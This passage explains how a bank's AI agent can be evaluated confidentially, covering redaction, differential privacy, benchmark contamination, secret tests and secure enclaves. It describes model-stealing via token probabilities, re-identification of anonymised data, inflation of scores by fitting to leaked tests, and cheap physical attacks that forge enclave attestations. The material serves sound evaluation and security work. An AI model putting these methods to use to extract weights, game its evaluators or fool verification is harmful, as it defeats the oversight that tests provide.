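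*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that uses the token probabilities a model returns to find its width and copy its last layer. This cost under $20 for two older OpenAI models, and finding the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $200. The last layer is only a small part of a model, but OpenAI and Google still changed their interfaces to block the method or make it more expensive. The method needs either probabilities for every token or a setting that lets customers raise and lower the scores of chosen tokens, so a supplier could give the verifier probabilities for only the few most likely tokens and switch that setting off.

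Testers can take away confidential knowledge in memory, even if they copy no files. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator who works for several AI developers could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. The same could easily happen with banks. A tester who has seen how one bank's filter stops a certain attack will probably think of that design when a second bank has the same weakness. A non-disclosure agreement formally covers this, but the first bank would find a breach very hard to prove. It could insist that the people who test its agent not work for a competitor for a year, but it would then lose some of the experience for which it hired a specialist.

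### Taking the customers out of the data

Synthetic customer data is the safest kind to test with, and it can look convincing. In *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026), 30 people tried to tell synthetic interviews from real ones and were right 49.3% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. But convincing text can still have the wrong mix of topics. If nobody thinks to include a customer who is disputing a refund on a dead parent's account, the test will not cover that case.

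Invented conversations can also identify real people. Wen and Li based their 822 interviews on public facts about real people and removed the direct identifiers. They then told language models with web search to identify each person. The five best configurations named the right person in 47% to 48% of the interviews. A bank that generates test customers by lightly altering real records could have the same problem, so it should build the customers from general categories instead.

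Redaction keeps the real conversations and removes the personal details. Tools differ in how much they catch. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) compared several using a program that turns résumés into profiles. Simple pattern matching caught 88.9% of the personal data and missed every name that was not already on its list. Three tools that also recognise names by context caught all the personal data. If the bank exported 10,000 conversations with three personal details in each, a tool that caught 88.9% would leave about 3,300 details in the files.

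Even removing every name may not prevent people from being identified. After Wen and Li masked the names of people, places and organisations, at least one model still identified the interviewee in 85.3% of a sample of interviews. That figure overstates the risk for a bank, because the sample included only interviews that a model had already identified before masking, and the interviewees had introduced themselves on Reddit and had web pages about their work. In a set of 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had anonymised, Wen and Li verified matches for 43, or 3.4%. Most bank customers have less about them online than a travel writer does, but a 3.4% match rate across 10,000 conversations would still identify 340 customers.

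Replacing details with plausible false ones worked better and halved the models' average accuracy. It can also spoil the test. If a tool changes a customer's age from 17 to 34 in the message but not in the account lookup, a correct answer about a youth account will look wrong.

How much redaction affects the verdicts depends on what the verifier is scoring. *Redakto* (2026), which presents a redaction tool, found that redacted legal and medical texts were about as useful as the originals for the tasks it tested. At the bank, whether a fee is right often depends on dates and amounts but hardly ever on the customer's name. The bank can measure the effect by scoring 200 conversations twice inside its network, once in full and once redacted, and counting the verdicts that change.

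The verifier's staff can use a controlled room at the bank to read the remaining conversations, which make no sense when redacted. Charnock and colleagues list document rooms, escorts, staff screening and accounts that expire as routine in other industries. Tlaie and Farrell add training based on real cases of mishandled information, and caution that confidentiality rules must not silence whistleblowers. The main drawback is time, since a reviewer reading 30 conversations an hour, without the verifier's usual software, needs ten hours for 300. The room also can't stop staff from remembering what they read, although it prevents them from copying it.

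### Releasing totals only

A stricter form of the split design lets only totals leave the bank's network, so the verifier learns how often the agent fails but not why.

Totals can also reveal information about individuals. Suppose the bank reports 40 failures among mortgage complaints, one customer asks it to delete her data, and the corrected report shows 39. Anyone who knows about the deletion then knows that she complained about a mortgage and that the agent mishandled her complaint.

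Written summaries of many conversations are riskier than counts. In Anthropic's Clio system, now called Anthropic Insights, language models remove personal details from conversations with Claude, group similar conversations and summarise each group. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio containing invented medical conversations. They assumed the attacker was an outsider who knew a few facts about a target and could add conversations to the data. In up to 65% of cases, the published summaries revealed the target's medical history, and the system's automated privacy check missed major leaks.

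In August 2026 Anthropic presented a pilot that lets outside researchers study Claude's use through such summaries. An outside firm that Anthropic had hired to attack the system could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit did not consider outsiders who plant conversations, and that opening the system to researchers gives more people a reason to attack it. Planting conversations may be impractical on Claude, where the attack might take millions of them. A bank's agent has less traffic to conceal any one conversation, and anyone with an account can talk to it. The bank should therefore release counts made by a script and keep free-text summaries internal.

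### A count with noise

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on what a published result can reveal about any one record. Let D be the bank's set of conversations and D′ the same set with one conversation removed. A method M of producing a result satisfies the limit, with privacy parameter ε (epsilon), if for every set S of possible results:

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × P(M(D′) is in S)

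The same must hold with D and D′ swapped. If ε is 0.5, then e<sup>ε</sup> is about 1.65, so no result is more than 1.65 times as likely with the conversation as without it. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that a particular failure was in the data could be at most 62% sure after seeing the result (1.65 ÷ 2.65).

The usual way to achieve this for a count is to add a random number from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical and peaks sharply at zero. Its scale is the most that one record can change the count, divided by ε. One conversation can change a count of failures by one, so with ε = 0.5 the scale is 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2. The scale is also the average distance between the noisy count and the true one.

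| | All conversations scored | Customers using a sign-language service |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 2,000 | 20 |
| Failures | 40 | 3 |
| True failure rate | 2% | 15% |
| Average shift from the noise | 2 ÷ 2,000 = 0.1 percentage points | 2 ÷ 20 = 10 percentage points |
| Shift that the noise exceeds one time in 20 | 0.3 points | 30 points |

For the full 2,000 conversations, the noise protects privacy with little loss of accuracy, because the sample itself is already uncertain by about 0.6 percentage points either way. For the group of 20, the published rate could well be 5% or 25%, so a serious problem for these customers would go unseen. Slides for NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* list this as a hazard of the method, which can hide or worsen unfair treatment of small groups. If the bank has more conversations from this group, the verifier can score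 them all. Otherwise, someone has to read the 20 in the controlled room.

Each additional release weakens the protection. If the bank publishes ten different counts over the same conversations, each with ε = 0.5, the total ε can reach 5, and the person who was 50% sure could become 99% sure. Keeping the total at 0.5 requires noise of scale 20 on each count, which shifts a rate over 2,000 conversations by about one percentage point. A breakdown by topic needs less noise for the same protection, because each conversation adds to only one of the counts. The verifier's software should draw the noise, and only once, because a bank that drew its own could redraw it until the failure count looked low.

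The guarantee in this example covers one conversation. NIST calls protection of a single event, such as one transaction, *event-level privacy*. A customer with 30 conversations in the sample can change the count by up to 30, which raises ε for that customer from 0.5 to 15 and makes the guarantee worthless. The bank could include at most three conversations per customer and triple the noise, which would shift the result by about 0.3 percentage points in a sample of 2,000 conversations. It could also sample one conversation per customer, but then people who contact the bank often, perhaps because the agent keeps failing them, would count for less.

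More elaborate systems have the same limit. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) is a differentially private alternative to Clio that groups chatbot conversations and describes each group. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) points out that Urania's formal guarantee also covers one conversation, and that protecting a whole user requires a cap on what each user contributes. Google applied the method to requests for its image generator in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026). The method describes well what people ask for, so it could help a verifier write representative questions without reading anybody's messages.

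### What happens to exposed tests

Scoring inside the network protects the customers but exposes the verifier's questions to the bank and, if the model is hosted, to its supplier. Leaks of this kind are common in research. *TRUCE* cites a survey in which 42% of the papers reviewed may have leaked test data, about 4.7 million items in total, to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. These papers tested the models through interfaces whose terms allowed the data to be reused.

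The bank is most likely to compromise the test unintentionally, and without training a model. Suppose the agent gets 50 of 1,000 questions wrong, and an engineer adds a document that answers those 50. A retest with the same questions would show no errors, but the error rate on new questions would still be nearly 5%. If the bank later fine-tunes a model on its logs, and the logs include the test, the score will rise again. Nobody would notice, according to *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), because the usual training measurements look exactly as they would if the model had really improved.

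Published evidence on how much exposure to a test inflates scores comes from developers' models and public tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce parts of some programming problems or their official solutions from memory. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified.

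*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) estimates how much leaked test questions inflate models' scores. The researchers gave four base models (models before the training that turns them into assistants) a few solved test questions and let them keep writing. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in one programming test with their official solutions, including a spelling mistake from the original. Its average over 20 tests was the highest of the four at 85.17, but fell to the lowest, 68.55, when the researchers marked every leaked item wrong. That drop overstates the inflation, because the model could presumably have solved some of those items without having seen them. Two of the other models lost less than 1.5 points, so heavy contamination is avoidable.

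Fresh questions give a more direct measure. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) cites an experiment in which accuracy fell by up to 13% for some families of models on new school mathematics problems that closely resembled a well-known set. Exposure to similar questions can also raise scores. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a limited amount of data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models, could produce a relative gain of up to 112% on a test drawn from the same source.

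Exposing a test does not always inflate scores by much. *GIM* (2026) compared the public and private halves of a test across 47 model configurations and found almost the same results on both, with a correlation of about 0.97. Trask and colleagues cite evidence that the inflation grows with the amount of leaked material and the size of the model. One bank's 1,000 questions would be a tiny part of a supplier's training data, so I expect the supplier to be a smaller worry than the bank's own repairs.

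A secret test prevents only some of this. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) classifies contamination by which remedy fails against it, and finds that keeping the questions private blocks one of five routes. The examples below apply this classification to the bank.

| Route | Example at the bank | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The questions themselves leak | The bank adds the test answers to the agent's documents | Keep the questions private |
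| The source of the questions leaks | The model learned the bank's public help pages in training, so a correct answer does not show that the document search works | Use questions that need several documents |
| The outcome is already known | The verifier tests fraud detection with a famous case that the model has read about | Use cases that were unresolved when training ended |
| The pattern is familiar | The agent handles standard overdraft questions and fails on unusual ones | Change names and amounts, add irrelevant details, and compare scores |
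| The agent finds the answers during the test | The answer file is in a folder that the agent can search | Isolate the file and read the traces |

### Reserve sets, fresh tests and single use

A reserve set is the part of the test that the verifier holds back. Suppose the bank has seen 700 questions and the verifier has kept back 300 similar ones. If the agent gets 1% of the seen questions wrong and 4% of the reserved ones, the difference is unlikely to be chance, and the verifier should report the 4%.

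Repeated scoring also makes the reserve of hidden questions a less reliable test, even if the bank never reads them. An engineer who edits the agent's instructions, asks for a new score and keeps every edit that raises it will slowly fit the agent to those questions. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), which discusses contests with hidden test images, recommends a strict limit on submissions for this reason. The verifier could give the bank one score per round of repairs, rounded to the nearest percentage point.

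Using each question only once is the most complete remedy, but it takes the most work. If a question takes ten minutes to write and check, 1,000 take about 167 hours, more than many pairs of firms in the Singapore pilot spent on the whole job. Generating questions from templates and the current tariff takes much less time, but the pattern becomes familiar after a few rounds. A sensible compromise is to write new questions for the difficult topics and generate the rest.

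The verifier can also keep the correct answers and the scoring method on its own server, as in *DEP* (2026), a system for running tests remotely. The bank then sees only the questions, but the agent's answers have to leave the bank's network. That is tolerable if the customers in the test are invented, but much less so if they are real.

Contracts can protect confidential material where the technology does not. The rules for the private part of *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate screens, are a useful template. Whoever runs the tested model must agree not to train on the questions, have staff read them or keep them beyond temporary logs. The test does not go ahead without an adequate promise. The bank could agree to such terms itself, but the supplier would have to agree to them for the hosted model.

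### Five ways to run a private test

*TRUCE* compares five arrangements for testing a model on private questions and reports timings for three of them on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

| Arrangement | What the parties must trust | Time per question |
|---|---|---|
| The tester uses the model owner's interface | The owner, who sees the questions | Not timed |
| The tester runs an open model on its own machines | The tester, to run the test correctly | Not timed |
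| A third party runs both | The third party, who sees the questions and the weights | 0.0530 seconds |
| An enclave runs both | The hardware | 0.0535 seconds |
| The two sides compute jointly on encrypted data | The cryptography and, in the fastest versions, that both sides follow the protocol | 12.3 seconds |

In the last arrangement, called secure multi-party computation, the two sides' computers exchange messages that look random and compute the result together, without either side learning the other's secret. This method takes about 230 times as long as using the third party's machine, but 1,000 questions would still need only about three and a half hours. Network traffic is a bigger obstacle, since each question required about 39 gigabytes and 1,000 would require 39 terabytes.

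These figures are for a model on its own, and nobody in the *TRUCE* experiments encrypted the other parts of a system like the bank's agent. A third party is the most practical of the five for a whole agent without special hardware, if the bank will send it a staging copy with invented customers. The supplier would still see the questions unless it also handed over its model. (Double-blind evaluation, which hides the tests and the weights from each other, relies on enclaves.)

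### Findings that nobody can check

Secret tests are hard to challenge. If the verifier reports that the agent failed 50 questions and shows none of them, the bank cannot reproduce the failures or argue that the answer key is wrong. An insurer reading the report also cannot tell whether the questions were sensible.

Answer keys contain more errors than one might expect. OpenAI had at least six engineers examine each of 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that one of its models often failed. Because they had the tests, the engineers were able to find serious faults in 59.4% of the problems, mostly checks that rejected correct solutions or required something the problem had not mentioned. Three experts had already reviewed every problem before the benchmark came out. The share for the whole benchmark is probably lower, since the model had struggled with these problems, but a bank would want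 to dispute the questions its system failed.

Faults in a test can change the conclusion drawn from it. Cruz and Aji describe a school mathematics test on which two models made the same number of errors. On a corrected version of the test, one model made eight times as many errors as the other.

One proposed remedy is to make the secrecy temporary. Organisers publish a hash of the encrypted test, competitors freeze their models, one team runs all the models under the same conditions, and the organisers then release the questions and scoring code. In the bank's case, the verifier would hash each question with its answer, its scoring rule and a long random number. Before the test, the verifier would give the bank the hashes and the bank would freeze the agent. Afterwards, the verifier would release the used questions, and the bank could check them against the hashes, rerun them and dispute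 the scoring. The verifier would have to write new questions for the next test.

If the verifier wants to reuse the questions, an independent auditor can pick 100 at random to check, and the verifier reveals only those. By the arithmetic in *TRUCE*, if 5% or more of the full set were faulty, the chance that all 100 would be good is at most 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.6%. The hashes stop the verifier from substituting better questions once it knows which ones the auditor picked. They do not prove that the verifier used the same set in the test, but the auditor can look for the 100 questions in the bank's logs.

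Disputes can make the reported error rate too low, because the bank has no reason to challenge a mark in its favour. Suppose the scorer wrongly failed 20 answers out of 1,000 and wrongly passed 20 others. These mistakes cancel out, so the reported error rate of 5% is correct. If the bank then successfully contests the 20 wrong failures, the rate falls to 3%. The auditor should therefore also check a random sample of the answers that passed.

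Some tests do not need to be secret. If the bank has 200 fees and the verifier asks about every one in several wordings, the bank can see the questions in advance, because an agent taught all 200 correct answers will quote customers the right fees. Secrecy matters when the questions are a small sample of those the agent could face, as with attacks, disputes and unusual requests.

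## Testing inside encrypted hardware

If the verifier installs its software in the bank's network, the bank's administrators can read the test questions. An enclave is meant to prevent this by encrypting the data it processes, so that anyone who controls the rest of the machine through software sees only scrambled data. The verifier can put its questions and the model supplier its weights into the same enclave, and the test can run without either seeing the other's secret. Both still have to trust the chip's manufacturer and, as attacks published in 2025 showed, anyone with physical access to the machine.

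### From a key in the chip to a test result

The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for the matching public key, which lets anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. The chip encrypts its memory with a separate key that it creates when an enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops.

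An enclave can run any software, including a program that copies the questions and sends them to the bank, so the parties need proof of what is running. As the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next layer before handing control to it, from the firmware up through the operating system to the test program. Engineers call these hashes measurements. A common way to combine them is:

new value = hash(old value, hash of the next layer)

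The final value depends on every layer and on their order.

The chip signs this value, and the signed statement is the attestation. It also includes a random number chosen by whoever asked for it and a public key that the enclave created when it started. The random number prevents anyone from replying with an old statement. The verifier uses the key to set up an encrypted connection, so its questions can reach only the enclave it has just checked.

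A hash means little to a verifier who doesn't know which software produces it. With a reproducible build, anyone can compile the published source code, get the same program bit for bit, and work out the hash that the chip should report. The verifier can leave this work to others because, as Trask and colleagues point out, one honest rebuilder who publishes a mismatch can expose a substituted program. Nobody outside Intel or AMD can rebuild the chip's firmware, because its source code is closed. The parties can only insist on a recent version, which the attestation identifies.

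Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which need the same protection. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the main processor and the GPU each produce a signed report, and the connection between them is encrypted. The GPU releases its session keys only after the reports pass verification.

So far this protects one customer from a cloud company. A test has at least two parties who distrust each other, so both have to check the same attestation and approve the same code. With the bank's model supplier as the model owner, the procedure that Trask and colleagues propose would go roughly like this:

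1. The supplier and the verifier agree on the test, on what may come out of the enclave (a count of wrong answers, say, or the answers themselves) and on who receives it.
2. One of them rents the machine and starts the enclave. This party can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
3. Both request an attestation and compare it with the value they expect.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, each uploads a mock version of its material, such as a fake model with the same interface, for the other to practise on.
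5. Each uploads its real material and code over an encrypted connection.
6. Each reads the other's code and approves it. The enclave runs nothing until both have approved.
7. The enclave runs the test and releases the agreed result. It then shuts down, and anything left in it is deleted.

A host that can switch off the hardware could stop a run when it expects a bad result and blame a technical fault, so the parties should agree beforehand to report interrupted runs.

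Inspecting code is harder when parts of it are confidential. A supplier's serving software can reveal how its model is built, and a verifier's scoring program may be the most valuable thing it owns. Trask and colleagues let each party hide parts of its code, provided that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The verifier then knows that the hidden code does arithmetic on its questions and cannot send them out, but it doesn't know what the arithmetic is.

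The software also has to lock out its own administrators. Anyone who can log in remotely after the attestation can change the program while the signed statement still describes the old one.

Attestation verifies how a test was run but not whether the test was a good one. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* states this explicitly for grant applications. The signature shows that the declared model and scoring rules processed an unaltered application, but the score may still be unfair. Similarly, if the verifier's answer key has the wrong overdraft fee, the enclave will produce a wrong result with a valid signature.

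### GPT-2 and five rows of biology

The first practical trial between two organisations took place in 2024. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops the open-source software PySyft, ran it with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the enclave, which ran on Microsoft's cloud with an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100 GPU. Anthropic's side supplied GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, as a stand-in for its own. The institute's side supplied five rows from a public set of biology questions.

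Nobody had a real secret at stake, and the setup would not have protected every secret anyway. Beers and Toner (2025) note in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* that Anthropic could read the institute's evaluation code. The researcher could also see the model's design.

With everyone on one call, the parties needed 28 minutes and 3 seconds to write, approve and run the test, which asked GPT-2 a handful of public questions. The machines took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the other 27 minutes or so reaching agreement. Participants found that the system showed them too much technical detail, and asked for something closer to the padlock icon in a web browser.

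### The cost of an enclave without a GPU

*Attestable Audits* (2025) also connects the test to later use of the model. In an optional first step, an enclave compresses the supplier's model and signs a statement linking the hash of the original to the hash of the smaller version. In the second step, an enclave loads the model, the audit code and the questions, runs the audit in a sandbox so that neither side's code can interfere with the enclave, and publishes one overall result in a public log. In the third, a user sends a question to the model in another enclave, which checks the model's hash against the log, stops if it doesn't match, and signs each answer together with the audit result.

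The last step would help with the problem of operators making their own records. The bank could show an insurer a signature the chip made while the agent was answering a customer, instead of a hash that a bank employee computed.

The researchers built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B. They ran 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks, on general knowledge, summarising and toxic language, and repeated the runs on three ordinary machines.

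| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | No enclave, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Cost relative to the GPU | 48 times | 22 times | 25 times | 1 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Correct answers on the knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |

The paper's introduction puts the cost of the enclave run at 2.2 times that of processor inference and 21.7 times that of GPU inference. The first figure matches the table (5.80 ÷ 2.61), but the table shows the enclave run costing about 48 times as much as the GPU run (5.80 ÷ 0.12). The 21.7 figure matches the cost of the processor run without an enclave divided by that of the GPU run (2.61 ÷ 0.12).

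Most of the extra cost comes from running without a GPU. Even the factor of 2.2 overstates the effect of encryption, which reduced speed by only about 10%, from 2.04 to 1.84 tokens per second. The cost doubled because the prototype needed an eight-core machine to give the enclave four cores. Suppose the bank's verifier collects 5,000 answers of 200 tokens each, a million tokens in all. This would cost $58 and take more than six days on the prototype, compared with $1.20 and under an hour and a half on the GPU. Both amounts are trivial, but six days is a long time to keep a staging copy unchanged.

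The compression step is less convincing. The signed statement proves that the small model came from the large one, and the paper treats an audit of the small model as a valid approximation, but the two can behave differently. The uncompressed model, used in the GPU run, scored 7.5 percentage points higher on the knowledge test, though a difference in context size also contributed. A supplier that deploys the full model should have it tested, which current GPU enclaves make possible.

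### A closed model and unseen questions

In August 2026, Google announced the first trial with real secrets on both sides, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). Trask and colleagues give the details in a technical paper.

The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights Google DeepMind does not publish. It ran on a Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor and one H100 GPU, and PySyft handled the uploads and approvals. AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, tested the model with prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. These prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed, and covered hazards including weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. AVERI's staff held the keys to the prompts and outputs and did the scoring. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test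 with its own private prompts about harmful content in Singapore.

This trial was a large step up from testing GPT-2 on five public questions. It shows that two organisations with something to lose can complete the whole procedure. It provides less evidence about the model, because the paper reports no scores. The paper's figure of less than 5% extra computing time comes from Nvidia, not from measurements in the trial.

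Trask and colleagues admit several gaps. Gemini's serving software used proprietary functions that the team didn't have time to replace with open ones, so nobody outside Google could inspect all of the code or restrict it to the approved list. AVERI knew and accepted this. Outsiders also couldn't fully reproduce the enclave's operating system, because each build takes a private signing key as an input. Google's own service signed and checked the attestation.

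These gaps matter more together than separately. The usual argument for enclaves is that the cloud company and the chip manufacturer would have to collude to cheat the customer. In this trial, Google owned the model, ran the cloud and verified the attestation, so it controlled most of the system that was supposed to hide AVERI's questions from it. AVERI was well protected against accidents, such as its prompts ending up in a log that somebody later used for training, but much less protected against a deliberate attempt by Google to read them. Accidents are probably more common, so the trial still improved on an ordinary interface with a promise not to keep logs.

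A bank could avoid part of the problem by renting the enclave from a cloud company that doesn't make the model. The verifier could also ask somebody other than the cloud company to check the attestation.

### Internal signals without the weights

All three trials involved sending inputs and reading outputs, which is black-box access with better secrecy. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes using the same hardware for deeper tests, with "glass-box" access that lets an evaluator watch the model's internal activity but not take the weights away. This access is a more detailed version of the "de facto" white-box access that Tlaie and Farrell described in 2025.

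In this design, an enclave holds the model and the evaluator's test, and a standard interface lets the test read or alter particular internal signals. All output passes through a checkpoint that limits how much leaves the enclave, because enough internal signals can reveal facts about the weights. For instance, a probe that detects invented answers could read thousands of activations inside the enclave and send out one number per question.

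According to the proposal, the enclave part is ready for production, but the interface for internal signals still has to be built and validated. Since then, the Brussels think tank Pour Demain has tested part of the design on machines from Tinfoil, a company that sells enclave hosting. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes the trial from Tinfoil's side. Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight H200 GPUs and used a tool from the UK AI Security Institute to copy out the model's activations as it ran.

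Encryption made this kind of test 33% to 38% slower, compared with about 7% for ordinary use of GLM-5.1. Normally the software records the long sequence of GPU operations needed for each token and replays it with one instruction. The activation tool only works with that shortcut switched off, so the processor has to issue every operation separately over the encrypted connection. For evaluators who want internal signals, the tool itself adds much more delay than encryption does. For a second model in the same measurements, switching to the tool without encryption made each run about 3.5 times as long, up from 0.445 seconds to 1.567.

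The trial did not settle the difficult parts of the proposal. The weights of GLM-5.1 are public, so no owner had to decide whether the protection was good enough. Pour Demain showed that the access controls work as designed, but did not have a skilled attacker try to smuggle weights past them, a little at a time, in results that look harmless. The hardware also has a gap, because H200s do not encrypt the data that passes between GPUs, and a model of this size sends such data for every token.

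The trial also does not show that glass-box access finds more faults. In the auditing games described earlier, investigators with internal tools often did no better than those who only asked questions. For the bank's agent, glass-box access would be worthwhile mainly for checking claims about hidden behaviour in the model.

### How much slower an enclave is

Published figures for the slowdown range from about 1% to more than 100%, largely because the software and workloads differ. Verma and Drean (2026) explain in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* that a GPU calculates at full speed in an enclave, since data inside the GPU and its own memory is not encrypted. The slowdown occurs when data, commands or timing signals cross between the processor and the GPU, or between GPUs. Each crossing needs encryption and extra copying, and some make the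 processor wait when it would otherwise prepare the next step.

| Who measured | Work | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Verma and Drean | Answering, with software adapted to enclaves | As low as about 1% |
| Verma and Drean | Answering, with unadapted software and many users at once | About 30% |
| Verma and Drean | Answering, with unadapted software and few users | Over 100% |
| Verma and Drean | Further training of a model | 18% to 32% less work done |
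| McCann-Sayles and Verma | Reading internal signals | 33% to 38% |

Verma and Drean work for Tinfoil, which has a commercial interest in enclaves, but they report higher overheads than NVIDIA does. NVIDIA reports minimal overheads for its newest chips, based on tests that used one of the adapted programs. Phala, which also has a commercial interest in enclaves, measured performance losses of 13% to 22% for ordinary language models on the same generation of chips, and up to 25% for models that use only part of their network for each token.

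None of this would stop the bank from testing in an enclave. A 30% slowdown would lengthen the five-hour test run described earlier to six and a half hours, and a 100% slowdown to ten. The slowdown matters more for a production agent, which handles a million conversations a month with customers who notice the delay. The bank might therefore test in an enclave and run the agent outside one, but it would then lose the signed link between the tested system and the one in use.

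### Who holds the machine

An enclave protects data from an administrator who attacks through software, but is more vulnerable to someone who can open the machine. These physical attacks became much cheaper in 2025.

| Attack | Published | What it undermined | Cost of equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | 2025 | Secrecy of enclaves on Intel and AMD servers with an older type of memory | Under €50 |
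| WireTap | September 2025 | An older kind of Intel enclave, including the key that signs attestations | Under $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Current Intel and AMD enclaves, in some cases including the signing keys | Under $1,000 |

KU Leuven, whose researchers developed Battering RAM with British colleagues, said the attack extracts sensitive information from highly protected cloud servers. TEE.fail is the most serious of the three for AI testing. Its discoverers said they had taken secret attestation keys from fully updated machines, and that such keys also undermine the protection of Nvidia's GPUs (The Hacker News, 2025). The GPU's protection relies on the processor's, so breaking the processor's protection also breaks the GPU's.

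A stolen signing key does more damage than a leaked set of questions, because whoever has it can produce a valid attestation for a machine that isn't running an enclave. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an engineer who builds systems on enclaves, reports that an attestation forged in the TEE.fail research contained nonsensical measurements but still passed Intel's check at the highest level of trust. A remote verifier would see a correct signature and upload its questions. The attacker could read them and send back invented results.

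The manufacturers do not dispute that the attacks work. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), an announcement covering its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 server processors, repeats the company's earlier position that the product is not designed to resist this type of physical attack. SC Media reported that AMD takes the same view and that neither company plans a fix. The affected machines will therefore probably remain vulnerable for as long as they are in use.

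These results also correct the double-blind paper, in which Trask and colleagues write that a cloud provider who physically inspected the memory could not recover the data. They do add that trust in the system breaks if a chip's secrets leak, as happened with TEE.fail. Software attacks also remain possible. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) extracted a root secret from an older generation of AMD server processors without physical access.

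For the bank, everything now turns on whose building the machine is in.

| | VPC without an enclave | VPC with an enclave | On-premise with an enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the bank's administrators read the tests by software? | Yes | No, unless the enclave has a flaw | No, unless the enclave has a flaw |
| Who can open the machine? | The cloud company | The cloud company | The bank |
| Who would have to cheat for the bank to see the tests? | The bank alone | The bank and somebody at the cloud company | The bank alone |

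In a VPC, the bank would need help from someone inside the cloud company's data centre to tamper with the hardware. Large cloud companies guard these buildings with armed staff, biometric locks and constant surveillance, so a bank employee is unlikely to reach the machines. Protection depends on keeping people away from them, because a TEE.fail attack takes about 15 minutes, according to the same post. A bank that hosts the system on its own premises controls access to the server room and also administers the software.

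The risk also depends on how valuable the secret is. Few banks would commit fraud to read 1,000 questions about overdrafts, especially if the verifier will never use them again. But a leading model's weights are worth vastly more than the $1,000 of equipment, so a supplier has good reason to refuse to put them in an enclave on a customer's premises, even if the verifier is happy to put its questions there. With an open-weight model, only the questions are at risk, and an on-premise enclave still stops a network intruder or a merely curious administrator. *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, similarly concludes that enclaves in general have vulnerabilities and lack security certifications, but add a significant further layer of defence.

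The verifier also has to find out where the machine is, which a plain attestation from Intel or AMD doesn't show. According to the post on physical integrity, someone could run Google's published firmware on a machine in a basement, and the Intel attestation would look just like one from Google's data centre. Some cloud services, including Microsoft's, Amazon's and the Google service used in the Gemini trial, add their own signature. Intel has designed a standard way for any hosting company to sign for the machines it controls, but the tools for it were not yet available when the post appeared. Such a signature helps only as far as the verifier trusts the host, so one from the bank itself would be of little use.

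Running the same test on two makes of enclave is a partial remedy. It makes the result more trustworthy, because a forged result from one enclave would probably differ from the genuine result from the other. But it also makes the secrets less safe, as *Attestable Audits* notes, because breaking either enclave is enough to expose them.

Another approach relies less on the chips. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, concerns checks between parties with very little trust in each other. It requires guarding and inspection but not chips that both sides trust. For a bank that runs its AI on its own premises, a modest version might be a locked cabinet in a third party's data centre, with a log of everyone who opens it. This would move the machine off the bank's premises, which may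 defeat the purpose of running it there.

### Many chips, live tools and slow approvals

Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on a single GPU, but the largest models need many. Enclaves can now use several GPUs at once, which *Attestable Audits* described as unsupported in 2025. The 2026 measurements include models spread over eight GPUs in one machine. The newest Nvidia chips also encrypt the links between GPUs, unlike the H200s. Trask and colleagues name models that span several machines as the next milestone. The 2024 trial's write-up warns that, at that scale, the timing of messages between GPUs might reveal how a model is built.

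The models in the trials only answered prompts, but the bank's agent also calls tools. This creates a new problem, because an enclave keeps secrets by blocking outgoing messages, and every tool call sends one. If the agent in the enclave queries the bank's real account system for a customer's overdraft history, the bank learns what the test question was about.

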